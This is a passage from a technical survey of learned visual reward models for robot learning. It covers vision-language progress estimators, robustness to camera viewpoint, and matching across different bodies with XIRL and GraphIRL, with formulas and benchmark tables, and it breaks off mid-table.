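If a model scores a failure at 0.7, a mediocre attempt at 0.6 and a success at 0.9, it ranks two pairs correctly and one incorrectly, so τ is 0.33. Training on progress labels alone gave a time correlation of 0.93 but a τ of 0.31 on new scenes, so a model can evidently track elapsed time well and still be poor at recognising failure. Adding comparisons raised τ to 0.54, and adding failed attempts raised it to 0.64, while the time correlation hardly changed.

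Liang and colleagues then used the scores to train a real robot arm that started with a 20% success rate. It reached 85% in at most 45 minutes with Robometer, and 55% with RoboReward. RoboReward often gave the maximum score for picking up the wrong object, which ended the attempt early and reinforced the mistake.

### Rewards without reward training

Some methods use a vision-language model as it is. Chen, Harrison and colleagues (2026), in *TOPReward*, show the model the video up to time t with a statement that the robot completes the task, and have it judge whether the statement is true. They ignore the answer it would write and read off the probability it assigns to the word "True":

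$$r_t=\log p(\text{True}\mid \text{video up to } t,\ \text{instruction})$$

The natural log of a probability of 0.02 is −3.9, that of 0.5 is −0.69 and that of 0.9 is −0.11. Using the probability avoids having the model write percentages, which smaller models do badly. On 497 successful attempts, the scores from an open 8-billion-parameter model had a rank correlation of 0.94 with time, compared with 0.86 for Robometer. The same 8-billion-parameter model reached 0.32 with an earlier method, in which it wrote a percentage for each of a set of shuffled frames.

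Scores depend heavily on the details of the prompt, and formatting it as a chat message can lower them substantially. Gemini 2.5 Pro requires that format, which may be why it scored only 0.43 on another collection, where the smaller open model scored 0.87.

The curves can make a failed attempt look like a success, because Chen and colleagues rescale each attempt so that its lowest score becomes 0 and its highest becomes 1. If the probability of "True" rises only from 0.01 to 0.03 in a failed attempt, the rescaled curve still climbs from 0 to 1. Rescaling also requires scores from the whole attempt, so a learner in training has to use the raw score.

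Liang and colleagues tested the same method on attempts of mixed quality and got a τ of only 0.13. Each group's method did best on its own benchmark, but the results are compatible because one benchmark contains only successes and the other tests whether a method can tell successes from failures. In a robot experiment in *D&A* (Memmel, Yin and colleagues, 2026), the task was to pick up an ice cream cone, but TOPReward also gave high rewards for picking up a banana. Chen and colleagues do report that their scores change with the instruction, so the weakness may depend on the model and the scene.

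Asking a stronger model directly for rewards has a similar weakness. Memmel and colleagues gave GPT-5.3 a video of a robot folding a shirt, told it that the robot was unfolding the shirt, and asked for a reward for each moment. The model wrote a short program that measured how much the pixels changed between frames. Like a motion template, this program rewards movement whether or not it serves the task.

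Their remedy, called Describe & Assess (D&A), splits the work into separate model calls that share no context. One call lists the objects in the scene. Another, whose prompt omits the task, describes what the robot does with them. The last call takes the description and the instruction, writes down what success would look like, and scores each moment against that. With GPT-6 Astra as the underlying model, D&A ranked first on the RoboReward benchmark among the methods Memmel and colleagues compared, which did not include Flora. D&A requires no robot data, and the same prompts work with each new model.

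A model can do well overall and still miss the moment when an attempt goes wrong. Leng and colleagues had people label every half-second of 40 attempts by two-armed robots. Prompted directly, GPT-6 Astra detected none of the moments of failure. Flora, whose training included labels of this kind, detected 53% of those moments but also marked about 11% of the normal ones as failures. Penalizing an agent for these false alarms may teach it to avoid moving.

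### One demonstration as the scale

A written instruction specifies the goal but not how much progress each stage represents. Touching a drawer handle could count as 20% progress or 60%. *Yuheng* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) resolves this by using a demonstration again. The designer takes at least two frames from one successful video and assigns a progress value to each. In the sweeping task, these could be the frames with zero, one, two and three blocks in the zone, labelled 0, 0.33, 0.67 and 1.

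The model receives the instruction, these keyframes with their values, and the learner's current image. It outputs a probability π for each keyframe, and the progress is the average of the values p, weighted by these probabilities:

$$\hat p=\sum_i \pi_i\,p_i$$

If three keyframes have progress values of 0, 0.33 and 0.67, and the current image gets 0.1 for the first, 0.7 for the second and 0.2 for the third, the progress is 0.7 × 0.33 + 0.2 × 0.67 ≈ 0.37. Changing a keyframe's value adjusts the progress scale without retraining. When Liu and colleagues relabelled the middle keyframe of a drawer-closing task from 20% to 60%, the prediction for that moment moved from 20.3% to 59.9%.

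The training set has only 16,321 attempts, but its labels took more work to produce. Large models first wrote a fixed scoring guide for each task and then used it to score the attempts, so a robot's progress score stays level when it stalls and falls when it drops its object. People checked the labels in the benchmark, where 60% of the 1,101 attempts are unsuccessful. The agreement in the table is averaged over the order of moments within an attempt, their order across attempts, and the final outcome. The error is in percentage points of progress.

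| Model | Goal given as | Agreement | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yuheng, 27 billion parameters | Keyframes and text | 75.7% | 9.8 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Keyframes and text | 75.5% | 12.0 |
| Yuheng, 4 billion parameters | Keyframes and text | 73.3% | 11.3 |
| GRM 2.0, a newer version of Robo-Dopamine | First and last frame, and text | 64.9% | 21.9 |
| Flora | Text | 64.1% | 19.1 |
| Robometer | Text | 63.5% | 22.9 |
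| RoboReward, 8 billion parameters | Text | 61.3% | 18.5 |

The two leaders are practically tied, and GPT-6 Astra judged the final outcome correctly slightly more often. Yuheng's lead over the lower-ranked models depends on its scored labels as well as its keyframes. When Liu and colleagues trained the larger Yuheng model with keyframes and ordinary t/T labels, its agreement fell to 58.5%, below Robometer's. The benchmark may favour Yuheng somewhat, because its labels come from the same procedure that produced Yuheng's training data.

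Yuheng also comes closest to the original aim of using a human video as the goal. Given four keyframes of a human hand putting a cucumber in a crate, the larger model's progress estimate reached 97.6% for a two-jawed gripper and 90.1% for a five-fingered robot hand in successful attempts. In a failed attempt, the estimate rose to 42.3% when the hand grasped the cucumber and dropped to 1.1% after the cucumber fell. These are three attempts at one task, chosen as illustrations. Liu and colleagues suggest using the estimates as a potential for reward shaping, but they have not reported training a robot with them.

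### Choosing a measure

The best choice of similarity measure often depends on the form of the goal. Zhang and colleagues' survey notes that language is easy to supply but leaves physical details open, while goal images and demonstrations capture those details but are sensitive to viewpoint and embodiment. If the designer of the sweeping task can photograph the finished table through the learner's own camera, a hand-written measure or VIP may be enough. If the only demonstration is a film of a person, a model with labelled keyframes fits better, provided it gives low scores to a few deliberately failed sweeps.

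A histogram is also fast enough to compute at every step, whereas a model with billions of parameters may be practical only for scoring a few frames or the end of each attempt.

| Measure | Data needed | What it tolerates | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written | One goal picture or video, and settings tuned for the task | Differences in colour, size and steady speed | A turned camera, missing body parts or background movement distorts the distance |
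| Paired encoders | Matched pairs for every kind of goal | Any difference that the pairs cover, even sound against image | Pays reward in states that no pair contained |
| Pretrained features | About a dozen videos of the task | A human hand in place of a robot arm, and doors of other colours | Misses faint changes, such as clear liquid in a glass, and assumes a fixed viewpoint |
| Value pretraining | A large collection of unlabelled human video, then one goal image per task | New tasks and objects, if the goal image comes from the learner's world | Leaves most simulated kitchen tasks unsolved, and breaks down if trained on only a few videos |
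| General reward model | Thousands to a million attempts, including failures, or none if prompts suffice; then an instruction or labelled keyframes | New tasks, robots and views, but unevenly | Gives high scores to failed attempts or to the wrong object |

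## When the camera stands somewhere else

A quarter turn of the camera cut the hand-written reward from 0.75 to 0.40 for the same sweep. Scores from learned measures also change when the camera moves. Better training can correct some of these changes, but others arise because the image lacks the necessary information.

### What one picture leaves out

A camera shows each visible point where the straight line from that point to the lens crosses the image. If a block lies a distance X to the side of the camera's central line of sight and a distance Z in front of the lens, it appears

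$$u=f\,\frac{X}{Z}$$

pixels from the middle of the picture, where f is the focal length in pixels. With f = 500, a block 10 cm to the side and 1 m away appears at u = 50. If the gripper pushes it another 10 cm sideways, it moves 50 pixels. If the gripper pushes it 10 cm further from the camera, it moves less than 5 pixels. A block on the central line doesn't shift at all and only looks about 9% smaller. A reward computed from this picture hardly changes during the push, although a camera at the side of the table would show the same movement clearly.

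A failed attempt can also look finished on camera. Tu, Tan and colleagues (2026) point out in *AnyviewMeter* that a cube on top of another cube can look like a cube behind it. For example, a camera might be 50 cm above the table and 60 cm in front of a 4 cm cube. A second cube stacked on the first has its centre 6 cm above the table. If the second cube instead stands on the table 5.5 cm behind the first, its centre lies on the same line of sight. It looks only 8% smaller, and the front cube hides the gap between them. With this camera, a learner could probably collect most of the reward for stacking by placing the second cube behind the first.

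The robot can also block the camera's view. If its arm covers the target zone, the picture may be the same whether the third block is inside the zone or just outside it. Any reward that depends only on that picture then gives both scenes the same score, however good the encoder is.

An encoder can learn to ignore differences in how two pictures show the same information. For example, turning a camera on the spot shifts and stretches the picture but doesn't change which objects hide which. Depth is harder, but shadows and apparent size give clues, and an encoder trained on these cubes might pick up the 8% difference. A single picture gives no clue about anything hidden behind the arm. A model that takes a whole video can use earlier frames in which the block was still visible, but if there are none, only another camera helps.

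### Three remedies from 2017

Sermanet, Lynch and colleagues (2017), in *Time-Contrastive Networks*, trained an encoder on scenes that two phones filmed at the same time. One phone showed the view of the person pouring a drink, and the other moved freely around the scene. Two frames from the same moment show the same state from different directions, so training pulls their embeddings together. Two frames from slightly different moments look similar but show different states, so training pushes them apart. Let x be a frame, p the simultaneous frame from the other phone, and n a frame from another moment of the same recording. The encoder f should satisfy

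$$\lVert f(x)-f(p)\rVert^2+0.2<\lVert f(x)-f(n)\rVert^2$$

If the two squared distances are 0.5 and 0.6, the encoder falls 0.1 short of the required margin, and training adjusts the encoder. Pulling matching images together would not be enough on its own, because the encoder could match every pair perfectly by giving all images the same embedding. To keep neighbouring moments apart, the encoder has to capture what changed between them, such as the tilt of the bottle.

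The reward compares the learner's frame at each step with the demonstration's frame at the same step. If D is the distance between their embeddings, the reward is

$$R=-a\,D^2-b\sqrt{c+D^2}$$

where a and b are weights and c is a small constant. The first term gives a strong signal when the learner is far off. Close to the goal D² hardly changes, and the second term keeps rewarding small improvements.

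For the main experiment, the encoder learned from about an hour of video, split equally between people pouring, people handling cups and bottles in other ways, and robot arms. A robot arm then practised pouring beads, with a single video of a person pouring a liquid as its demonstration. After ten rounds of ten attempts, it consistently poured most of the 189 g of beads. With a different demonstration, this took 20 rounds. The robot did not learn the task with features from an image classifier, or with an encoder trained on the same recordings without matching the two views.

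Sermanet and colleagues also tested how well each encoder finds the corresponding moment in another pouring video. The average error was 18.8% of the video segment's length with two-view training and 25.8% with single-view training. The image classifier's features had an error of 29.8%, slightly worse than picking frames at random (28.1%). Clear liquid remained difficult even for the two-view encoder, which was wrong 31.5% of the time about whether the cup contained any. Guessing would be wrong about half the time. The robot's orange beads were probably easier to see.

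In a separate test on copying human poses, Sermanet and colleagues trained with cameras at 0, 60 and 120 degrees and tested at 30, 90 and 150. Errors rose at the new angles but stayed below those of a model that had learned only from people imitating the robot's poses.

Stadie, Abbeel and Sutskever (2017), in *Third-Person Imitation Learning*, did without simultaneous recordings. Their reward is the probability, according to a classifier, that two frames four steps apart come from an expert. If all the expert frames came from the demonstrator's camera and all the others from the learner's, the classifier could simply learn to recognise the camera. Stadie and colleagues therefore added unsuccessful attempts from the demonstrator's environment. They also trained a second classifier to recognise the environment from the same features, and changed the features to make that harder. The combined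 loss is

$$\mathcal L=\mathrm{CE}\big(C(\sigma_t,\sigma_{t+4}),\,\text{expert?}\big)+\lambda\,\mathrm{CE}\big(E(G(\sigma_t)),\,\text{environment}\big)$$

Here σ stands for the features of a frame, C and E are the two classifiers, and CE is the cross-entropy, a standard measure of classification error. G passes the features forward unchanged but reverses the sign of the training signal going back. As a result, E learns to recognise the environment, while the network that computes the features learns to remove the information that identifies it.

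In simulation, the method worked for moving a point to a target and for reaching with a two-jointed arm when the two cameras were about 40 degrees apart. Results were somewhat worse than with demonstrations from the learner's own viewpoint. As the angle between the cameras grew, the final reward fell fairly steadily in the point task but varied erratically in the arm task.

In a third task, balancing a pendulum, the method worked when only the pendulum's colour differed. It failed when the camera angle changed too, because removing the differences between the environments left too little information about the task. Setting λ too high also removes too much of this information in all the tasks.

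Liu, Gupta and colleagues (2017), in *Imitation from Observation*, took the opposite approach and translated the demonstration into the learner's view. Their network receives one frame of a demonstration and the first frame from the learner's camera. It predicts what the learner's camera would show at that point of the demonstration. The training data are pairs of demonstrations in different settings, aligned in time. The reward compares the embedding of the learner's current image $o_t$ with the average of n translated demonstrations:

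$$R(o_t)=-\Big\lVert E(o_t)-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}F(o_t^{\,i},o_0)\Big\rVert^2$$

E is the encoder, and F gives the translated embedding of frame $o_t^{\,i}$ from demonstration i, using the learner's first frame $o_0$. Because the encoder was trained only on successful demonstrations, it tends to place images of poor attempts too close to the expert's. In simulation, Liu and colleagues therefore added a small penalty for pixel differences between the learner's image and the translated image.

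Liu and colleagues' learner mastered four simulated tasks, including sweeping five balls into a dustpan from varying viewpoints. Stadie and colleagues' method had a 0% success rate on all four, but it was at a disadvantage because it removes the differences between only two environments, and these demonstrations came from many. In a ladling task, a real robot trained on 60 videos of a person got an average of 66% of the almonds into the pan. This result is only weak evidence that the method can handle differences between bodies, because the person and the robot used the same ladle and Liu and colleagues cropped the videos around it.

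All three methods need a separate model for each task and more footage than the one video that defines the goal. A single general reward model can handle many tasks, and its training data already include footage from many cameras.

### How much the viewpoint matters now

*ProgressLM* (Zhang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) measured how well vision-language models estimate progress when the demonstration comes from a different camera. Each model received key frames from a robot demonstration, labelled with their progress, and one image from an intermediate moment, taken from either the demonstration's camera or another one. The table shows the normalised error, where lower is better, and the rank correlation between the estimated and true order of moments, where 100 is perfect.

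| Model | Error, same view | Error, other view | Order, same view | Order, other view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProgressLM, 3 billion parameters | 10.3 | 15.2 | 93.5 | 88.8 |
| GPT-5 | 14.6 | 20.5 | 89.4 | 89.4 |
| Qwen3-VL, 32 billion parameters | 15.9 | 21.9 | 88.3 | 77.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 72 billion parameters | 16.8 | 30.9 | 83.9 | 50.7 |
| Intern3.5-VL, 14 billion parameters | 62.1 | 66.4 | 24.2 | −40.3 |

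GPT-5's errors grew by 40%, but it ordered the moments equally well from both views. Its estimates could still serve as a potential for reward shaping, which needs progress to rise and fall at the right times. A rule that ends the episode at 95% progress would be less reliable because it depends on the exact value. The Intern model tended to reverse the order of the moments when the view changed, so a learner trained on its estimates would get more reward for undoing the task.

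ProgressLM, which Zhang and colleagues trained for this purpose, had the smallest errors in both settings. But it wrongly gave no score for 11.7% of the images from the other view, compared with 0.1% from the same view. A learner would receive no usable reward for those images.

A different prompt can help some models without further training. Zhang and colleagues asked the models to find the key frame most similar to the image, then judge whether the image came before or after it. This prompt raised the larger Qwen2.5-VL model's rank correlation for the other view from 50.7 to 77.1, but it increased the 7-billion-parameter version's error from 36.5 to 47.1. These general models date from 2025, so newer ones may handle the change of view better.

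A reward model can take a written instruction instead of a demonstration, but its score can still depend on the learner's camera. *Disentangling Task-Relevant Latent Dynamics for Reward Modeling* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces DiTaR, a system meant to separate the task from the view. In the first training stage, a network reconstructs the end of a short clip from its beginning, the written instruction and a small code. The instruction already supplies the task, so the code is left to capture visual details that the text doesn't mention. In the second stage, a second code replaces the instruction and has to recover the task information from the video.

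Another network then predicts the second code from recent frames and the instruction. If the prediction error at step t is $e_t$, the reward is

$$r_t=\exp(-e_t)-\exp(-e_{t-4})$$

The reward is positive when the recent movement fits the task better than it did four steps earlier.

When Li and colleagues computed the reward for the same simulated attempts from a second camera, it changed by 3.2%. The reward from ReWiND, an earlier model that estimates progress, changed by 18.5%. They also turned the camera by 8 degrees or shifted its position, both in simulation and in real videos:

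| Reward model | 8° turn, simulated | 8° turn, real | Shifted camera, simulated | Shifted camera, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiTaR | 28.3% | 4.3% | 24.3% | 4.2% |
| VIPER | 40.9% | 16.1% | 44.6% | 10.2% |
| Diffusion Reward | 44.7% | 34.7% | 42.8% | 32.3% |
| ReWiND | 55.0% | 30.0% | 59.5% | 60.8% |

VIPER and Diffusion Reward get their scores from models that predict video. DiTaR's reward changed least in every column, but in simulation an 8-degree turn of the camera still changed it by more than a quarter. Shuffling the order of events in those simulated videos had about the same effect, lowering the reward by 28.9%. DiTaR does much better on real videos, perhaps because they make up 95% of its training data.

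A small change is a good sign only if the reward also responds to the task, since a constant reward would show a 0% change everywhere. Shuffling the events in the real videos raised ReWiND's reward by 19.1%, a flaw that robustness to the camera would not fix.

*MARVL* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined rewards based on CLIP, a network that places images and text in the same embedding space. The reward is the similarity between the learner's image and the written instruction. In a plot of images showing five tasks from three viewpoints, the embeddings grouped by viewpoint instead of by task.

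Their remedy uses one encoder for the scene and another for the view. In training, a decoder receives the scene code from one image and the view code from another, and must draw the first image's scene from the second image's view. This resembles the translation of Liu and colleagues, but the decoder is used only in training, and the reward uses the scene code alone. The method needed only 500 simulated images, which a program rendered automatically.

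To test the retrained CLIP reward, Zhou and colleagues switched to a random camera every five steps of a successful attempt. The original reward swung up and down with each switch, while the retrained version tracked progress on the task. They plot these curves for simulated scenes but give no numerical measure. In separate runs, policies for two tasks reached high success rates from each of three camera positions.

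Sudden changes of view are a particular problem for rewards based on decreases in distance, because a jump in the score can be rewarded as if it were progress. If the camera moves independently of the learner, these errors mostly add noise. A camera on the robot's wrist is riskier because the learner controls where it points and may learn to raise the score by choosing a certain angle, without moving any blocks.

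### Camera rays and a second view

Tu and colleagues started with Robometer, the general reward model trained partly on comparisons, and gave it information about the camera. For each patch of the image, a program computes the line in space along which the camera sees that patch. It describes the line by six numbers, called Plücker coordinates:

$$r=(d,\,m),\qquad m=c\times d$$

Here d is the line's direction, c is the camera's position, and × is the vector cross product. Two cameras that point the same way from different places have the same d but different values of m. Any other point on the line gives the same m as c does, so the six numbers specify which line the patch lies on but not how far along it the object is.

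With two cameras, the lines can also constrain depth. If patches i and j show the same point, their lines meet there, and

$$d_i\cdot m_j+m_i\cdot d_j=0$$

Suppose one camera stands at (0, 0, 0) and looks along the x-axis, and another stands at (2, −3, 0) and looks along the y-axis. Their central lines meet at (2, 0, 0), and the formula gives 0. Raising the second camera by 0.5 changes the result to −0.5, which means the patches can't show the same point. A result of 0 is weaker evidence, because parallel lines also give 0 and something may block one of the views.

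Tu and colleagues add the coordinates to the image features and to the attention mechanism, which determines how strongly parts of the input influence one another, rather than having the model apply this test as a fixed rule. They also let the two images from each moment influence each other before the model estimates progress. Training on 420 attempts per task, most with progress labels from the simulator, took about 3.6 hours on one graphics card.

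The table gives the mean error in progress, on a scale from 0 to 1, for camera angles within the range used in training.

| Task | Original Robometer, one camera | Fine-tuned, one camera | Fine-tuned, two scores averaged | AnyviewMeter, two cameras together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picking up a cube | 0.202 | 0.107 | 0.107 | 0.033 |
| Pushing a cube | 0.242 | 0.074 | 0.067 | 0.033 |
| Stacking cubes | 0.284 | 0.140 | 0.145 | 0.046 |
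| Inserting a peg | 0.161 | 0.059 | 0.052 | 0.028 |

Averaging often achieves little because a camera with a bad view still contributes half of the result. Suppose true progress is 0.5. The side camera gives the correct 0.5, but the front camera gives 0.9 because the cube behind looks stacked, so the average is 0.7. A model that receives both pictures can use the side view to work out where the cube in the front view is. Averaging can even make estimates worse than those from one camera. For the original Robometer, estimates from the best single camera had a correlation of 0.788 with true progress, and averaging them with those from the worst camera reduced this to 0.434.

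The second camera accounts for most of the improvement. Across all camera angles in the cube-picking task, the error with two views was 0.039 without rays and 0.035 with them. With one camera, the rays had a larger effect, cutting the fine-tuned model's error by 14% to 27%. The reduction was largest at familiar angles and about half as large at angles outside the training range. In the two-camera tests, one camera stayed in the same position, so the model could rely on one familiar view.

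Angles outside the training range can still increase the error with a single camera. In the pushing task, the ordinary fine-tuned model's error rose from 0.074 to 0.163 for cameras far to the side, while the error with two cameras rose only from 0.033 to 0.043.

On three real tasks with a fixed camera and a wrist camera, the mean error was 0.160 for the original model, 0.103 after ordinary fine-tuning and 0.081 with AnyviewMeter. The labels assumed that progress rises steadily with time, and the recordings contained no failed attempts. Tu and colleagues have not yet trained a policy on these rewards, so it is unknown how much the lower error helps a learner.

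### Setting up the cameras

**The simplest solution is to film the demonstration from the learner's camera position, with the same lens.** The shared position also has to suit the task. For sweeping, a camera above the table shows movement in every horizontal direction, but the arm must not block its view of the zone at the end of the sweep. For stacking, a side view is better, because one cube directly above another is hard to recognise from overhead. A designer who uses a video from the internet can't choose the demonstrator's viewpoint, but can often move the learner's camera to match it more closely.

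To check how much the reward depends on camera angle, the designer should record one successful and one failed attempt, then score both with the camera turned by about 4, 8 and 16 degrees. In a simulator, this only requires rendering the recordings again. If success scores 0.9 and failure 0.6 at the original angle, a turn that lowers the successful score to 0.85 is probably harmless, but one that lowers it to 0.65 nearly removes the difference. The designer should also shift the camera sideways, since turning it in place doesn't reveal anything that was hidden.

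**A second camera helps where the first view is ambiguous.** Placed at roughly right angles to the first, it shows movement along the first camera's line of sight. Giving both images to one model is best. If the model accepts only one image, the designer should test each camera separately before averaging their rewards, and leave out any camera whose rewards are higher for failed attempts than for successful ones.

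**Calibration is the last input to add.** The camera's position, direction and lens settings are useful only if the reward model can take them as input, and they are most useful when there is room for only one camera. A wrist camera needs a new position and direction for every frame, which the robot can compute from its joint angles. Tu and colleagues have not measured how calibration errors affect the reward, so if someone knocks the camera, it is safest to recalibrate it before training continues.

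## Comparing different bodies by their progress through the task

A hand and a gripper look different even with well-placed cameras. But when each has swept two of the three blocks into the zone, both are at about the same stage of the task. If an encoder gives their images similar embeddings because they show a similar stage, a program can compare the demonstrator's progress with the learner's without knowing which finger corresponds to which joint.

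### Sending a frame to another video and back

XIRL, the method of Zakka and colleagues, learns such an encoder from videos of several agents doing the same task, without labels for the stages, the bodies or the matching frames. It trains the encoder with temporal cycle consistency (TCC), which takes a frame from one video, finds its nearest neighbour in a second video, and then finds that neighbour's nearest neighbour in the first. If the embeddings reflect the stage of the task, the search should return to the original frame.

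A strict nearest neighbour jumps abruptly from one frame to another, so a small change to the encoder often has no effect on it and training has nothing to improve. TCC therefore uses a weighted average, the soft nearest neighbour. Let $V_i^t$ be the embedding of frame t in video i. Its soft nearest neighbour in video j is

$$\tilde V=\sum_k \alpha_k V_j^k,\qquad \alpha_k=\frac{e^{-\lVert V_i^t-V_j^k\rVert^2}}{\sum_l e^{-\lVert V_i^t-V_j^l\rVert^2}}$$

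The way back works the same, except that the program averages the frame numbers instead of the embeddings:

$$\mu=\sum_k \beta_k\,k,\qquad \beta_k=\frac{e^{-\lVert \tilde V-V_i^k\rVert^2}}{\sum_l e^{-\lVert \tilde V-V_i^l\rVert^2}},\qquad L=(\mu-t)^2$$

The loss L is the squared difference between the frame numbers where the cycle starts and ends. Training lowers the average loss over many frames and pairs of videos.

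XIRL's embeddings have 32 numbers per frame in the sweeping task, but one number is enough to follow a cycle by hand. Suppose the three frames of one video have the embeddings 0, 1 and 2, and the two frames of a faster video have 0 and 2. The cycle starts from the last frame of the slower video, which has index 2 because the count starts at 0. Its squared distances to the two frames of the faster video are 4 and 0, so the weights are 0.018 and 0.982 and the soft nearest neighbour is 1.96. On the way back, the squared distances from 1.96 to the three frames are 3.86, 0.93 and 0.001, with weights of 0.015, 0.279 and 0.706. The cycle ends at

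$$\mu=0.279\times1+0.706\times2\approx1.691,\qquad L=(1.691-2)^2\approx0.0955$$

Training can reduce this loss by moving the embeddings of different stages further apart. With embeddings of 0, 3 and 6 in one video and 0 and 6 in the other, the same frame returns to 1.9999. An encoder that gave every image the same embedding would do badly, because every cycle would end at the average index, 1, and the first and last frames would each have a loss of 1.

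But a low loss doesn't guarantee a correct match. In the example, the middle frame lies equally far from both frames of the faster video. Its soft nearest neighbour is their average, 1, and the cycle returns exactly to the start, although the faster video has no frame at that stage. Reversing the faster video would also leave the loss unchanged, because the formula doesn't compare the order of frames in the two videos. TCC tends to find sensible matches because a single encoder processes all the videos, so scenes with similar content can easily get similar embeddings.

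### The distance to an average goal

After training, Zakka and colleagues freeze the encoder φ and average the embeddings of the last frames of all N demonstrations. This average is the goal embedding g, and the reward for the learner's current image s is

$$g=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\phi(v_i^{L_i}),\qquad r(s)=-\frac{1}{\kappa}\,\lVert\phi(s)-g\rVert^2$$

Here $v_i^{L_i}$ is the last frame of video i, and κ is the average distance from the first frames to the goal, which keeps the reward in a convenient range. In the example both videos end at 2, so g = 2. If κ is also a squared distance, it equals 4, and the three frames of the slower video have rewards of −1, −0.25 and 0. The reward rises by 0.75 over the first half of the distance but only 0.25 over the second, so the reward signal weakens as the learner approaches the goal.

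The reward needs no reference video during training and does not depend on when the agent reaches each stage. A gripper that takes twice as long as the demonstrator still gets a reward of −0.25 when it reaches the middle stage.

### Four bodies, one sweeping task

To test the method, Zakka and colleagues built X-MAGICAL, the flat sweeping world used as an example throughout. Its four agents are a long stick, a medium stick, a short stick and the two-fingered gripper. They first trained each agent on the task with the true reward, then recorded 1,000 of its successful runs. The long stick took 48 steps on average, the medium stick 60, the short stick 82 and the gripper 111.

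In the main experiment, the encoder learned from the videos of three bodies, and the fourth body then trained on the resulting reward. The policy received the positions of the agent and the debris as numbers, so the images affected only the reward. Zakka and colleagues repeated this for each body and compared XIRL with three other learned rewards:

- a goal classifier, whose reward is the estimated probability that an image is the last frame of a demonstration
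- LIFS, which pulls matching states of different bodies together, but finds the matches by assuming that all bodies work at the same rate
- a single-camera version of the time-contrastive network, which learns from frames that are close together or further apart in the same video

XIRL learned the task in fewer training steps than all three other methods. The assumption behind LIFS is wrong here because the gripper takes more than twice as long as the long stick. TCC directly compares two bodies in many of its cycles, which the time-contrastive network never does. XIRL also learned at least as fast as an agent with the true reward. The true reward changes only when a piece of debris enters or leaves the zone, while XIRL's reward already rises as the agent approaches.

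This is strong evidence for transfer between simple simulated bodies. It is a fairly lenient test of transfer from a human demonstrator, because the encoder learns to ignore shape by training on three bodies of different shapes, which a film of one person doesn't provide. The training videos for each stick also included two other sticks.

In another experiment, Zakka and colleagues trained an encoder only on videos of people pushing an object, then used it to compute the reward for a simulated Sawyer arm with a similar task. The arm learned in fewer steps than with either the environment's sparse reward alone or Reinforcement Learning from Videos (RLV), an earlier method that requires people to label matching human and robot frames. The comparison with RLV is only approximate because its results came from the original publication, which used a different implementation of the learning algorithm.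 Zakka and colleagues did not train a real robot.

X-REAL, a collection of real footage filmed to check the reward, contains 93 demonstrations of moving five pens into one cup and then into another, using bare hands and tools such as tweezers and kitchen tongs. Average times ranged from 10.8 seconds for a whole hand to 38.1 seconds for a pair of clamps. In one video not used for training, a person left the pens in the first cup, and the final reward was about half that of a complete attempt. In another, a grabbing tool dropped the pens beside the second cup and got a low reward. These are single examples, but they show the distance can reflect a failure even when all the training videos were successful.

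### Relations between objects instead of pixels

XIRL's encoder still works from pixels, and its sense of progress deteriorates when the learner's world has different colours and textures from the videos. Kumar, Zamora and colleagues (2022), in *Graph Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Diverse Videos*, removed the pixels. Their method, GraphIRL, first uses an object detector to draw a box around each object in the frame, including the hand or gripper. Each object $o_i$ then becomes a list of numbers: the corners of its box and the distances from its centre to those of the other objects. The encoder combines a term for each object with a term for each pair:

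$$f(o_i)=\phi_{\text{agg}}\Big(\phi_s(o_i)+\sum_{j\ne i}\phi_{\text{in}}(o_i,o_j)\Big),\qquad \psi=\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^{m}f(o_i)$$

The three φ functions are small neural networks, m is the number of objects, and ψ is the embedding of the whole frame. A hand and a gripper just behind a block now differ only in the size and shape of their boxes. Training uses the TCC loss, and the reward is again the distance to an average goal.

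Kumar and colleagues repeated the four-body experiment but changed the environment's appearance between training the encoder and training the agent. The encoder learned from three bodies in the original X-MAGICAL, and the fourth body trained in a version with randomised appearance. The long stick succeeded 99% of the time with GraphIRL and 56% with XIRL, and the gripper succeeded 58% of the time with GraphIRL and 35% with XIRL. When the encoder learned in the randomised version and the agent trained in the original, GraphIRL did better for three of the four bodies.

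They also collected 256 videos of people reaching for a marker and 162 of people putting a peg in a box, and reused 198 videos of pushing from an earlier project. They then trained policies for an xArm robot in simulation and ran them on the physical robot. The table gives the number of successes in 15 trials.

| Task | XIRL | Hand-designed reward | GraphIRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a marker | 4 | 14 | 13 |
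| Pushing a cube to a target | 4 | 7 | 9 |
| Putting a peg in a box | 1 | 9 | 8 |

GraphIRL comes within two trials of the hand-designed reward in every row, so neither is clearly better. Its advantage over XIRL is large, but the comparison is not entirely fair, because during training GraphIRL got the boxes for the learner's side from the simulator's object positions, while XIRL had to work from images. Training on a real table would depend on the detector, and any object it missed would be left out of the reward.

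Treating pairs separately seems to help. In simulation, the pushing policy succeeded 80% of the time with separate treatment and 61% with a plain network that received all the objects in one list. Using only a quarter of the videos, or 49, lowered success to 67%.

### Speed and order

A reward based on distance to the goal ignores the route. That is an advantage for sweeping, but other tasks have steps that must happen in order, such as picking up a stick and then using it to push a bottle. To reward the correct order, a program has to compare the learner's whole video with the whole demonstration, which requires deciding which frames in the two videos correspond.

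The simplest rule matches frames by number, so frame 30 of one video goes with frame 30 of the other. The pouring robot trained with time-contrastive networks used this rule. If the videos differ in length, the program can instead match frames that are the same fraction of the way through. Dynamic time warping (DTW) is more flexible because it lets one frame match several frames of the other video. The matches can never go backwards, and the videos' first frames must match each other, as must their last frames. Among the matchings that meet these conditions, DTW picks the one with the lowest total distance between matched frames.

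Optimal transport treats each video as an unordered pile of frames. Every frame has the same weight, and the program looks for the cheapest way to assign one pile to the other. With T learner frames $o_t$ and n demonstration frames $\tilde o_j$, it solves

$$\min_{\mu\ge0}\sum_{t,j} d(o_t,\tilde o_j)\,\mu_{t,j}\qquad\text{with}\quad \sum_j\mu_{t,j}=\frac1T,\quad \sum_t\mu_{t,j}=\frac1n$$

and each learner frame gets minus its share of the cost as its reward.

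All of these rules can reward the wrong behaviour. Suppose the task is to push a block 6 cm, and the demonstrator speeds up after the first centimetre, so the video shows the block only at 0, 1 and 6 cm. The learner can move the block 1 cm per step and has nine steps. The costs in the table are distances summed over the matches, so lower is better. The last column is a total reward, explained below, so higher is better.

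| Learner | Block position at each step | Stretched timetable | DTW | Optimal transport | Ordered coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
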